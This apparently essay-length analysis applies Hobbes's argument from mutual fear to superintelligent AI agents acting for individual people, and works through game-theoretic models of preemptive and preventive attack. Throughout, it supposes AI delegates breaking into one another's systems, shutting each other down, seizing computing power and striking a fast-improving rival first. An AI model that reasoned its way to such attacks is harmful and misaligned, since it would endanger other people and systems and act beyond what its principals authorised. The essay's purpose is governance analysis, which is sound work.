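# Mutual fear, preemptive attack and the case for a sovereign over AI agents

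## Hobbes's argument from mutual fear and its application to AI delegates

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War and wanted to know how a society could avoid destroying itself through internal conflict. He gave his best-known answer in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common power over them, a condition he called the state of nature, will end up at war with one another even if most of them would prefer peace. Any of them can kill any other, and none can be sure who intends to, so the safest course for each is to strike first. Hobbes thought the only way out was a sovereign, an authority strong enough to enforce rules on everyone and protect them from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* counts him among a handful of great political philosophers, though later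 thinkers have mostly used his conclusions as a contrast to gentler ones.

Hobbes's argument now bears on artificial intelligence because some companies and writers want every person to have a superintelligent AI agent, far more capable than any human, that acts for that person with that person's authority. Such an agent is a delegate, and the person it acts for is its principal. The delegates of different people would deal with one another constantly, and their principals' interests would often conflict. One delegate could attack another by breaking into its systems, shutting it down, taking its money or computing power, or harming its principal. If Hobbes's argument applies to delegates, they would need a sovereign to keep them from attacking one another. Whether it applies depends on its premises, several of which are claims about human bodies and human promises.

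### Proposals for a delegate for every person

The most direct proposal comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement from July 2025, he proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence that would know its owner deeply and help with whatever goals the owner had. He contrasted this with a vision he attributed to others in the industry, in which superintelligence automates all valuable work under central direction and people live on a dole. He did not discuss what would happen when one person's superintelligence had reason to work against another's.

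In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, of August 2026, Zuckerberg described agents that work around the clock on their owners' health, careers and finances. He argued that a balance of power would keep this arrangement safe, because many agents with different loyalties would "check and compete with each other". He sees the danger in a single superintelligence, because people's values conflict and no one system could be benevolent to everybody.

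He supported this with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. The example helps him less than it seems to, because it already assumes a sovereign: lawyers argue in front of a judge whose rulings the state will enforce. His cybersecurity example has no judge. He wrote that one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, every system would become safer, since the agents would find and repair the weak points. Peace would then depend on defence being stronger than attack, whereas Hobbes thought attack was stronger among people in the state of nature.

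Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) describes in more detail what delegates might do for people. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. His title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier thinks AI agents could make bargaining cheap and easy. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would quote a high price to any diesel truck that wanted to use the street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route. He says explicitly that this needs a state. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay. The state's first job is to stop people who aren't party to any bargain, such as someone who plans to release a pathogen.

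Neither writer, then, puts delegates in a state of nature. Zuckerberg also keeps a government that enforces the law, and he wants the defenders who hold bad actors in check always to have more power than the bad actors do. Both writers leave open whether a government could still enforce anything on agents much more capable than its own officials. If it could not, the delegates would be back in Hobbes's condition even if the laws still existed. In that condition, Zuckerberg's expectation that comparable power for everyone will bring peace conflicts with Hobbes's view that comparable power leads to war when nobody is set above those who hold it.

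### Delegates as actors, principals as authors

Hobbes set out a theory of acting on somebody else's behalf in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. According to *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), the chapter has no counterpart in the earlier versions of his political theory. Hobbes calls someone who represents the words and actions of another, on the stage or in a court of law, an actor, and the one who owns those words and actions the author. When an actor makes a covenant (a promise to perform something later) with the author's authority, it binds the author as if he had made it in person.

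A delegate is an actor in Hobbes's sense, and its principal is the author. Andrea Baronchelli draws the same parallel in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). A person authorises an agent to buy, book and negotiate, and whatever it agrees within that authority binds the person. Simple delegates already exist. Baronchelli describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents running on Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees, with no human intervening in the haggling. In some runs, people were randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers, and those with the weaker one did not notice that they were worse off. The market does not test Hobbes's argument, because nothing in it resembled an attack, but it does suggest that giving everyone a delegate does not ensure that the delegates are equal.

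For Hobbes, an actor's covenant binds the author only as far as the actor's commission reaches, and anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the commission does so at his own peril. A party that faces a delegate therefore has to worry about both what the principal wants and whether the delegate will keep to what the principal allowed. Hobbes addressed the second worry by letting people demand proof of the actor's authority. That would help less with a superintelligent delegate, because proof of what a principal permitted is weak evidence of what the delegate will do.

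Hobbes also held that if an actor who has promised obedience acts against a law of nature at the author's command, the author has broken that law. On that view, a principal is responsible for a first strike that he ordered. But Hobbes assumed that the actor was human. He considered inanimate things, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, only as parties that someone else represents, and he denied that they could be authors. He did not consider a machine that represents someone else.

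### The argument in eight premises

The numbering here is a reconstruction, since Hobbes wrote continuous prose. It follows chapters 13 to 17 of *Leviathan*, and premise 4 also draws partly on *De Cive*, his earlier book, which appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651.

1. **Equal vulnerability.** Anyone can kill anyone else, by stealth or by joining with others.
2. **Equal hope.** People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hope of getting what they want.
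3. **Competition.** Some people want the same thing and cannot both have it, so they become enemies.
4. **Diffidence.** Nobody can reliably tell who will attack, so everyone has reason to distrust and fear everyone.
5. **Anticipation.** The most reasonable protection is to subdue others before they can endanger you.
6. **Standing war.** People who are ready to fight, and have no assurance that the others will not, are at war even while nobody is fighting.
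7. **Weak covenants.** Promises cannot end this war, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will perform after.
8. **The sovereign.** A power able to compel everyone can give that assurance, and nothing less can.

The conclusion is that people who want to stay alive have reason to set up a sovereign and obey it.

Hobbes's first premise, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, is that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that these differences don't matter enough because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by "secret machination" or in league with others who face the same danger. In the first chapter of *De Cive*, he argues that people who can do equal things to each other are equals, that killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, and that everybody can do it because the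 human body is brittle. Premise 1 therefore requires that nobody be safe from the rest, which is compatible with large differences in strength. It is far from obvious whether the premise holds for a superintelligent delegate that keeps copies of itself in many places, since it has no single body that others could destroy.

Setting science aside, Hobbes finds people even more equal in wits than in strength, and he playfully offers as evidence that everyone is satisfied with his own share. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want (premise 2), since nobody is so clearly outmatched that he gives up in advance. If two people then want a thing that they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies (premise 3). In *De Cive* Hobbes calls this the most frequent reason why people want to hurt each other. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he adds that their aim is mainly survival and only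 sometimes pleasure. Someone who plants, sows or builds can expect others to join forces to take the produce, and perhaps his life or liberty as well. The invader then faces the same danger from the next one.

Delegates would have things to compete for. In his 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg notes that computing power will always be finite, and he proposes to ration the paid part of it by auction. The bargaining Krier describes would go further, since a payment can settle many conflicts over things that two people cannot share. But bargaining is possible only if each side owns something. In chapter 13 Hobbes denies that there is any "mine" and "thine" in the state of nature, where a thing belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as he can keep it. Krier partly agrees, since he leaves the state to define and enforce property rights. So Krier's remedy for premise 3 works only where something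 like premise 8 already holds.

Diffidence (premise 4) was Hobbes's word for distrust of others and the fear that comes with it. In a note to *De Cive*, he defined fear as "a certain foresight of future evill", which shows itself in suspicion and precaution as much as in flight. He was replying to critics who objected that if people were so frightened of one another, they could not even have endured each other's looks. Foresight of harm does not require emotion, so an AI delegate that predicts an attack and plans around it has the only kind of fear the argument depends on.

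Hobbes's evidence came from people who do have a sovereign. They arm themselves for journeys, lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even against their own children and servants, although they know that there are laws and armed officers to punish anyone who injures them. This supports premise 4 well but gives premise 5 little support. People who lock their doors are defending themselves, and they do not usually go on to subdue their neighbours. To get from distrust to attack, Hobbes needs the further claim that defence will fail.

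Hobbes argues in chapter 13 that the most reasonable way to be safe is anticipation, which means mastering as many other people as one can, by force or trickery, until none is left with the power to do harm. He considers this "no more than his own conservation requireth", and holds that those who rely on defence alone will not last long. In later terms, he assumes a large first-strike advantage, meaning that a party is much better off striking first than being struck first. He does not measure this advantage and hardly argues for it. Zuckerberg in effect denies premise 5 for the digital world when he pictures agents that repair every system faster than others can break in.

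Hobbes thought that a state of war could exist without constant fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War is likewise "the known disposition" to fight, for as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary" (premise 6). The damage comes largely from the uncertainty. Nobody farms, builds or trades if someone may take the proceeds, and life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He thought kings were in the same posture towards each other, with guns on their frontiers and spies abroad, though their subjects' industry spared them the misery. This definition makes Hobbes's claim easier to satisfy than it sounds, and harder to refute, because a society of delegates with hardly any attacks could still be at war on his terms if each had to devote much of its resources to guarding itself against the rest.

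### Covenants and the sovereign

People in this condition can see that peace would be better. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes's first rule of reason is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up one's right to all things, provided that others do so too, because someone who gives it up alone makes himself prey.

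So they might promise each other to disarm. But if neither side has yet performed, one of them must go first, with no assurance that the other will follow. The first performer, Hobbes writes, "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes such a covenant void in the state of nature (premise 7). Hobbes qualifies this in two ways. First, the suspicion must rest on something that happened after the promise, because a danger that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Second, if one side has already performed, the other is obliged to perform even without a government. For example, a prisoner of war whose captor frees him in exchange for a promised ransom must pay it. In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says more bluntly that covenants become valid only once there is a civil power that can compel people to keep them.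 The earlier, qualified version is easier to defend, and it suggests that parties who could perform at the same moment, or in very small steps, would risk less by performing.

In chapter 14 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that people keep promises only from fear of the consequences of breaking them or pride in not needing to break them. He thought pride was too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. Oaths draw on fear of God, but he thought fear of other people was usually stronger. In his argument, fear drives people to attack, but it also makes them keep their word when the right authority inspires it.

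Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, contains the line that sums up premise 7, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes then argues for the sovereign partly by ruling out weaker arrangements. A small alliance gives no security, because a few extra fighters on either side can decide the outcome, which tempts an enemy to invade. A large multitude gives no security either if each member follows his own judgment, because they get in each other's way. Uniting for a single war isn't enough, because the unity lasts only until the common enemy has gone.

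Hobbes also considers the objection that bees and ants live together without government, so people should be able to as well. He lists six differences between these creatures and people, three of which are relevant here. Among bees, the private good is the same as the common good. Bees also lack the art of words, which people use to make good look like evil and evil like good. Finally, bees agree by nature, whereas people agree only by covenant, which is artificial and needs a common power to make it last. AI delegates would resemble people in the first two respects, since each would serve a different principal and all would be skilled with language. The third difference does not fit them, because Hobbes did not consider creatures whose makers could choose their dispositions. Developers might train delegates to keep the peace with each other, and their agreement would then be artificial without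 being a covenant.

The remaining remedy is for them all to confer their power on one man or one assembly. Each covenants with every other to authorise whatever this representative does for the common peace and safety, on condition that the other does the same. The sovereign is therefore an actor in the sense of chapter 16, with a whole people as its authors, and delegates under a sovereign would be representatives who themselves had a representative over them. A sovereign can also come to power by conquest, which Hobbes thought just as good. He also argued that the sovereign's power must be absolute, which is a stronger claim than premise 8. Under a sovereign, performing first becomes safe because the other side has something to fear if it defaults. For the same reason, anticipation is no longer the best protection.

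The argument depends on a sovereign stronger than those it governs. Premise 8 requires an exception to premise 1, one party whom the others cannot successfully attack. Baronchelli doubts that AI agents will have such a sovereign and expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. In Hobbes's terms, the platforms would be in a state of nature with one another.

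### Fear, gain and glory

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel in chapter 13. Competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence (fear of others) for safety, and glory for reputation, often over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Someone who attacks from diffidence would have no reason to attack if he knew he was safe, but an aggressor, who attacks for gain or glory, would do so even with nothing to fear.

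Attacks from greed and attacks from fear call for different remedies. To stop a thief, a sovereign must make theft leave him worse off. To stop a frightened person, it may be enough to protect him or convince him that nobody is about to attack him. A sovereign does both, which is one reason readers of Hobbes don't distinguish the two problems. Something less than a sovereign might be enough if most attacks came from fear, but not if most came from greed.

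In practice, motives mix. A person who subdues his neighbour for safety also gains the neighbour's land. Hobbes traced the endless pursuit of power partly to insecurity, arguing that people cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. In *De Cive*, he points out that glory depends on comparison, so people cannot all have it, and no division of the spoils can satisfy everybody. A delegate with no vanity of its own might still act on its principal's. If told to make its principal the richest person in town, it would have a goal that it could reach only at others' expense.

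### Whether fear alone is enough

Hobbes's own words support conflicting answers about whether people in the state of nature would still attack each other if none of them were aggressors. The question matters a great deal.

In chapter 13, Hobbes first presents anticipation as the reasonable response to diffidence, without mentioning anyone who loves conquest. He then adds a further reason, introduced by the word "also". Some people enjoy contemplating their own power and pursue conquest "farther than their security requires", so others, who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", must expand as well or perish. The word "also" supports reading him as saying that fear suffices and that the conquerors merely make things worse. But the fear in the earlier passage is of neighbours who arrive with combined forces to take what somebody has planted or built, and those neighbours come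 for gain. Without them, nothing in the passage explains why anyone should be afraid.

Hobbes is plainer in *De Cive*. In the first chapter he contrasts a temperate man, who allows others as much as he claims for himself, with a man of "fiery spirit", who thinks himself above the rest and wants licence to do as he likes. Both have a will to hurt, but the temperate man's comes from the need to defend himself, his liberty and his goods against the other's violence. In the preface, Hobbes answers readers who complained that his principle made everyone wicked by nature. He replies that it does not. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "we cannot distinguish them", so even the most honest people must suspect, anticipate and subjugate others.

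This is the strongest part of the argument because it assumes so little about human nature. Suppose one person in twenty is an aggressor and nobody can tell which. Any given stranger is probably harmless. Yet if trusting the wrong one gets a person killed, and striking the wrong one harms the attacker much less, a cautious person may strike. The other moderate people can reason in the same way, which makes them dangerous too, and soon each has more to fear from the nineteen than from the one. Hobbes did not spell out that last step, though it follows once premise 5 applies to everybody. The weak point is again the claim that a person loses less by striking than by guarding. If a locked door is good protection, people will respond to the few aggressors by locking their doors instead of going to war.

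Hobbes explicitly held that people will fight when a few of them are aggressors whom nobody can identify. His reasons also apply when there are no aggressors but people cannot be sure of that, since a moderate person would have the same evidence either way. He gave no good reason to expect war among people who all know that none of them is an aggressor, and who know that the others know it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate over whether Hobbes traced the war to short-sightedness, to a situation in which each person's rational choice is bad for all, or to the unruly passions of perhaps only a few. Game theorists have built rival models of the state of nature to try to settle it. The preface to *De Cive* suggests a combination, in which a few people have unruly passions and everyone else responds to them rationally.

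The difference matters in practice for delegates. If the trouble lies in telling aggressors from the rest, then anything that made intentions visible would reduce it, and the delegates might manage without a sovereign. But some delegates will probably be aggressors. Meta wants each agent to share its owner's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. Some of the billions of owners will want what belongs to others, and a delegate perfectly loyal to such an owner would act as an aggressor too. Only the legal and safety limits would then restrain it, and other delegates would have to trust that those limits hold.

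### Preemptive and preventive attack

Writers on war now distinguish two kinds of first strike. A party attacks preemptively when it expects the other side to strike soon. It attacks preventively when it fears that the other side may become a threat later.

Hobbes's idea of anticipation covers both preemptive attacks, on someone about to strike, and preventive attacks, on someone who could become a threat later. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, a person goes on mastering others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him", and others can have that power without being about to attack. The preventive reasoning is clearest in the first chapter of *De Cive*, where Hobbes discusses how to treat people who are temporarily weaker, such as children or the sick. He argues that it makes more sense to secure their obedience now than to wait until they are "full growne and strong" and then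 fight them without being sure of winning. He says nothing could be more absurd than to let a weak person go and so make him both strong and an enemy.

The two fears call for different assurances. Good evidence that the other side does not currently plan to attack could be enough to stop someone from attacking preemptively. Someone considering a preventive attack may accept that evidence and still strike, because the other side's plans can change once it has the upper hand. He needs a commitment that will hold in the future, which brings back the problem of covenants in premise 7.

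Preventive fear could be the more serious kind among AI systems because their power may grow so fast. In the 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg warns that a self-improving system might in theory get a hundred or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's computing power. The simplest safeguard he sees is for several laboratories to reach that stage at around the same time. If one pulled ahead, the others would have Hobbes's reason to attack it while they still could, even if its aims were peaceful at the time.

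## Formal models of when fear alone leads to attack

Hobbes argued that frightened people attack first, but he did not say how likely an attack must seem before a peaceful person strikes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to calculate that threshold. Theorists model the state of nature as a choice between waiting and striking, and give each outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more a party prefers that outcome. Interpreters of Hobbes have used this method since David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). They disagree about which payoffs fit Hobbes's text, and the choice of payoffs determines whether people in the state of nature attack from fear or for gain.

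### Which game Hobbes described

Gauthier took the state of nature to be a prisoner's dilemma, and the philosopher John Rawls called it the classical example of one. The main alternative model is an assurance game. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of two parties who choose at the same time.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait (W) | 4 | 4 |
| The party strikes alone (S) | 5 | 3 |
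| Both strike (B) | 1 | 1 |
| The party waits and the other strikes (V) | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in one payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by striking whether it expects the other to wait (a payoff of 5 instead of 4) or to strike (1 instead of 0). The other party reasons the same way, so both strike and get 1 each, when they would have got 4 each by waiting. Gauthier compared this to the problem of international disarmament.

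Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that fear plays no part in this game. A party with these payoffs would attack even a neighbour it knew to be harmless, so it is an aggressor and no reassurance could change its mind. The game does not describe Hobbes's moderate people, who would be content with what they had if others left them alone.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton each supposed, in a 1986 book, that the same people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Repetition gives even a greedy person a reason to hold back, because the victim can retaliate later. Kavka also pointed out that someone who always attacks first shows the others that he is a danger they should eliminate. But repetition doesn't help if the players know when their dealings will end. Neither has anything to lose by attacking at the last meeting, so neither can reward the other for keeping the peace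 at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. If they don't know when their dealings will end, players who care enough about the future can either keep the peace or settle into permanent war, and the model does not predict which.

Hampton explained the war by arguing that some people are short-sighted and overlook what they could gain by cooperating later. Schaefer and Sohn reply that fights would then happen only when someone was foolish, whereas Hobbes thought that striking first was reasonable. Repeated meetings also don't change the motive to attack, since at each one a party would still gain in the short run by striking someone peaceful.

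Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues for the other column of the table. There a party prefers peace to striking a peaceful neighbour (4 versus 3), and strikes only if it thinks the other is likely enough to strike. Only this reading isolates fear, because a party that felt safe would have no reason to attack. Moehler bases it on the distinction between Hobbes's second law of nature, about giving up the right to all things, and his third, about keeping covenants. On Moehler's account, people in the state of nature face only the problem in the second law. They are willing to stop fighting but have no assurance that everyone else will stop too. Moehler thinks cheating becomes a problem only after people have formed a society.

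The assurance game doesn't show that there will be a war. If each party expects the other to wait, both wait, and neither would gain by attacking instead. Game theorists call this kind of stable outcome an equilibrium, and the game has a peaceful one as well as a violent one. Schaefer and Sohn add that the game leaves out people who enjoy conquest, whom Hobbes plainly included.

*Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers 2011) models two aggressors who meet as players in a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderate people as players in an assurance game. When an aggressor meets a moderate person, they play a mixture of the two games called the assurance dilemma. The aggressor attacks regardless, so the moderate person has to attack too if he knows this. Usually he does not know whom he has met. Eggers thinks he will then follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the act whose worst result is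 least bad. The worst result is to wait while the other attacks, so he attacks. This leads to the war Hobbes describes, but maximin ignores probability, so a person who followed it would attack a stranger over a one-in-a-million risk.

Eggers is more persuasive about where the fear comes from. Sometimes two people need the same thing to survive, such as the last of the food, and there is no peaceful outcome because whoever gives way dies. Even if these contests are rare, people who know they might end up in one try to collect enough goods and power to avoid it, and attack peaceful neighbours in the process. If this is right, the state of nature can turn violent even when nobody loves conquest, but only if there is scarcity.

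### The threshold for striking first

The assurance game can replace maximin with a calculation. Suppose that a party puts the chance that the other will strike at p. On average it gets (1 − p)W + pV from waiting and (1 − p)S + pB from striking. If W exceeds S and B exceeds V, striking is better when

p > (W − S) / ((W − S) + (B − V)).

Here W − S is what a party loses by striking someone who would have left it alone, and B − V is what it saves by striking when the other was going to strike anyway. With the assurance payoffs in the table (4, 3, 0 and 1 for W, S, V and B), both differences are 1, so the threshold is one half. Moehler's own example has harsher payoffs, with 0 if both strike and −2 for a party that waits while the other strikes, so his threshold is one third. In a prisoner's dilemma W − S is negative, so a party strikes however small the chance that the other will.

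Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, described an early version of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the critical risk. He was thinking about nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and he assumed that a side striking first would do equally well whether or not its enemy had been about to attack, which makes B equal to S. If both are 3 in the assurance game, the threshold falls from one half to one quarter. The lower threshold fits a party fast enough to strike before the other can act.

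In Ellsberg's version, the threshold falls as the first-strike advantage (S − V) grows. He used this to criticise a proposal to put slow, poorly protected American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would do little to deter one, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet Union would then have more to lose by waiting, and more reason to think the Americans were tempted to strike. Missile submarines had the opposite effect, because they could survive an attack and retaliate without adding much to an American first strike. The amount of fear needed to start a war therefore depends partly on the equipment the parties choose.

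A sovereign changes the payoffs too. Moehler imagines a person who would get 6 by cheating undetected but −2 if caught, because the sovereign would take his life. If he thinks he has a three in eight chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3 to him on average, less than the 4 he gets from cooperating. Any chance above one in four would be enough to deter him. On these numbers, a sovereign that catches only a minority of offenders can make an aggressor prefer cooperation, as a peaceful person does, so his neighbours have less to fear from him.

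### How fear spreads through a population

Few strangers are dangerous enough to meet a threshold of one half, but the other party has a threshold too and may attack because it is afraid.

Suppose that people meet in random pairs, and everyone knows how thresholds are distributed but not anyone else's threshold. Ten per cent are aggressors, and the other 90% have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 80%. Everyone can work out that at least 10% will strike. One in eight of the peaceful people has a threshold below 10% and will therefore strike too, bringing the total to 21%. Everyone can work this out as well, so people with thresholds between 10% and 21% now have reason to strike. The share climbs to 34%, 48%, 64%, 82% and then everyone. People can reach this point by reasoning alone, before anyone has attacked or even met an aggressor.

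If every peaceful person's threshold were 0.2 higher, these thresholds would run from 0.2 to 1.0. There would be as many aggressors as before, but a 10% risk would not frighten anyone else into striking, so the share who strike would stay at 10%. This population could also recover from a panic. If people began by expecting 90% to strike, 89% would, then 87%, and the share would keep falling until only the aggressors struck.

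The two populations differ in how many people are easily provoked. Fear grows whenever the share of people who would strike at a given level of risk is greater than that level. The number of aggressors matters less, although fear would never start to grow without any. If only 1% of the first population were aggressors, and the rest still had thresholds from 0 to 0.8, everyone would still end up striking, but the reasoning would take fifteen rounds instead of six.

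Following all fifteen rounds is hard for people, because each person has to reach the end of the chain and believe that others will too. If people stopped after a round or two, much of the population would stay at peace. Laboratory experiments can show how many rounds people actually follow. Superintelligent delegates could presumably follow the whole chain, so in the first population they would be more dangerous to one another than people would be.

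### False alarms, hidden aggressors and talk

The idea that fear can multiply in this way goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still become its victims, as each side's fear fed the other's. In his formal model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the process starts because a false alarm might lead either side to attack by mistake. Each side therefore has some reason to fear even an enemy that wants peace. That fear makes each readier to attack, which gives the other more to fear.

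In Schelling's model, the risk of a mistake can lead to attack even when neither side is an aggressor. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) argues that this risk is real because even a government with cool-headed leaders decides imperfectly in a crisis, when evidence is incomplete and the people present vary. Whether a small risk of error grows into a large risk of war still depends on the thresholds. Ellsberg suggested that the effect matters most when both sides' critical risks are low.

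Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström replaced the false alarm with doubt about what the other side wants. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm, which can take any value on a continuous scale, but not the other's. Almost every government would prefer that neither armed. A very small share would arm whatever the other did. The chance of facing one of these leads governments that are nearly as inclined to arm to do so too, which leads slightly less inclined governments to arm, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if governments vary enough in how they value the outcomes, an arms race can be certain even when the share that would arm regardless is close to zero.

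By contrast, Andrew Kydd's 1997 model has only greedy states and security-seeking ones. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, because there are no intermediate types through which fear could spread. Hobbes similarly divides people into the moderate and the vainglorious, so whether a few vainglorious people would start a war depends on how much the moderate ones differ from each other.

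Baliga and Sjöström also prove that talk can stop the spiral, even though nobody can enforce what the governments say. Every government wants the other to stay unarmed, which gives it a reason to send a soothing message. Fairly tough governments send a hawkish message anyway, because they mainly want to do whatever the other side does. The hawkish message makes the other side more likely to arm, but it also removes any doubt about what the other side will do. The most peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones both send a dovish message. That message carries some information because it rules out the fairly tough governments, and if the most aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero. A dovish message can still be a lie. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 and did not intend to respect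 his treaties.

Talk would not help in two cases. If the danger comes from a faulty warning system, as in Schelling's model, stating good intentions will not fix it. And if the first-strike advantage is large, Baliga and Sjöström think the parties are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would strike even if it believed the other's promise to wait. Hobbes assumed a large first-strike advantage. If delegates had one too, they could not rely on talk alone to keep the peace.

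### Two models of Hobbes's argument

Hun Chung's 2015 model of the state of nature, which Schaefer and Sohn summarise, is a Bayesian game, in which players hold probabilities about whom they face and update them. Players are either moderate people or dominators, and dominators would attack a peaceful neighbour. Chung proves that war is the only equilibrium if dominators make up a large enough share of the population, or if people value their own lives arbitrarily highly.

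The threshold formula shows how the second case could work. The worse it is to wait and be killed, the larger B − V becomes, and the threshold falls towards zero. Schaefer and Sohn answer that Hobbes didn't value life that highly, because he wrote that pain could lead people to count death as a good. Also, someone who cares only about staying alive might die in a fight he started, so his fear of death pushes the threshold towards zero only if striking first is safe. Suppose he is certain to survive if nobody strikes, and has a 95% chance if he strikes someone peaceful, 50% if both strike, and 20% if he waits and the other strikes. His threshold is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or one in seven, however much he values his life.

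Fewer dominators were enough to cause war in Peter Vanderschraaf's 2006 computer simulation, in which people learned from experience what worked best for them. Even a tiny share of dominators tended to drive everyone towards war, but there was no war without them.

Schaefer and Sohn wanted to prove the same kind of result by deduction, as Hobbes would have, and without assuming that anyone enjoys dominating others. In their trust-unravelling model, two people each choose to cooperate or to defect, which stands for attacking. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Purely selfish players would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but most players also dislike inequality. Each values an outcome at his own money minus α (alpha) times the gap between the two amounts, where α measures how much he dislikes inequality. Defecting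 alone is therefore worth 3 − 3α. If his α is above one third, this is less than the 2 he gets from mutual cooperation, so he prefers peace. If it is below one third, he defects whatever the other player does. Players cannot see each other's α.

In Schaefer and Sohn's illustration, α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. One person in six has an α below one third and will defect, so at most 83% cooperate. People with an α below 0.5 will cooperate only if more than 83% of others do, so they defect too, which leaves 62.5%. Even the most peaceful people, with an α of 1, need at least two-thirds of the others to cooperate, so nobody does. Schaefer and Sohn prove that the same happens however small the share below one third is, provided that it isn't zero.

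If people could see each other's α, any two with values above one third could safely cooperate. In this illustration, that is 69% of all pairs, and only uncertainty prevents them from cooperating. This would be a strong reason to make delegates' intentions visible, if there were a way to do it.

The result depends on everyone in the illustration being easily provoked. Nobody will cooperate unless at least two-thirds of others do, so everyone defects once the chance of meeting a defector exceeds one third. Schaefer and Sohn accept that some cooperation could survive in a more altruistic population. They call their assumption fairly weak, but it has the same effect as spreading thresholds from 0 to 0.8 instead of from 0.2 to 1.0.

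They also count it as an advantage that nobody in their model has to enjoy domination. That is true, but the people below one third would still attack a harmless neighbour for a dollar, so they are aggressors in the sense used here. Schaefer and Sohn concede that only Moehler's game has no such people, and in that game peace is possible. So none of these models makes war certain among people who are all peaceful, know that they all are, and never attack by mistake. Hobbes's argument is stronger if there are a few aggressors, because war can then be certain even for people who never meet one, as long as enough of the others are easily provoked.

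### More than two parties

All the calculations so far involve only two parties. A society of delegates would have a great many, and a party in such a society can be very likely to suffer an attack without having a good reason to attack anyone.

Suppose that a party faces 100 others, each with an independent 1% chance of attacking it. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4%. The threshold of one half should not be compared with this total, though the total is higher, because destroying one of the others would reduce the danger only to 63.0%. The party would have to destroy 90 of them to bring the danger below 10%. If each strike carried a 1% risk of the party's own destruction, striking would make it no safer, because each strike would add as much danger as it removed.

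The arithmetic supports Hobbes's advice to master everyone who could be a danger, insofar as striking only a few would be pointless. But striking first is worthwhile only for a party that can subdue nearly everyone at little risk. Anyone else has hardly any reason to strike first and a strong reason to want protection from all the others at once, which a sovereign would provide. If most of the danger came from one party, the two-party threshold would again apply to striking that party.

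### Attackers that nobody has seen

In all these models, each party knows who the others are. The Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, concerns civilisations that cannot know who else is out there. It holds that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. In a related argument, Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis warned in 2018 that two civilisations unable to communicate might fall into a "Hobbesian trap".

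In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, answers the Dark Forest argument with a model that also covers open networks of autonomous software agents. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of the question and found that ten assumed a known set of players. In Dam's model, no agent can be sure it knows about everyone nearby. An agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. Agents it has not seen may attack the first agent, help it, or strike the one it has located, possibly in response to its choice.

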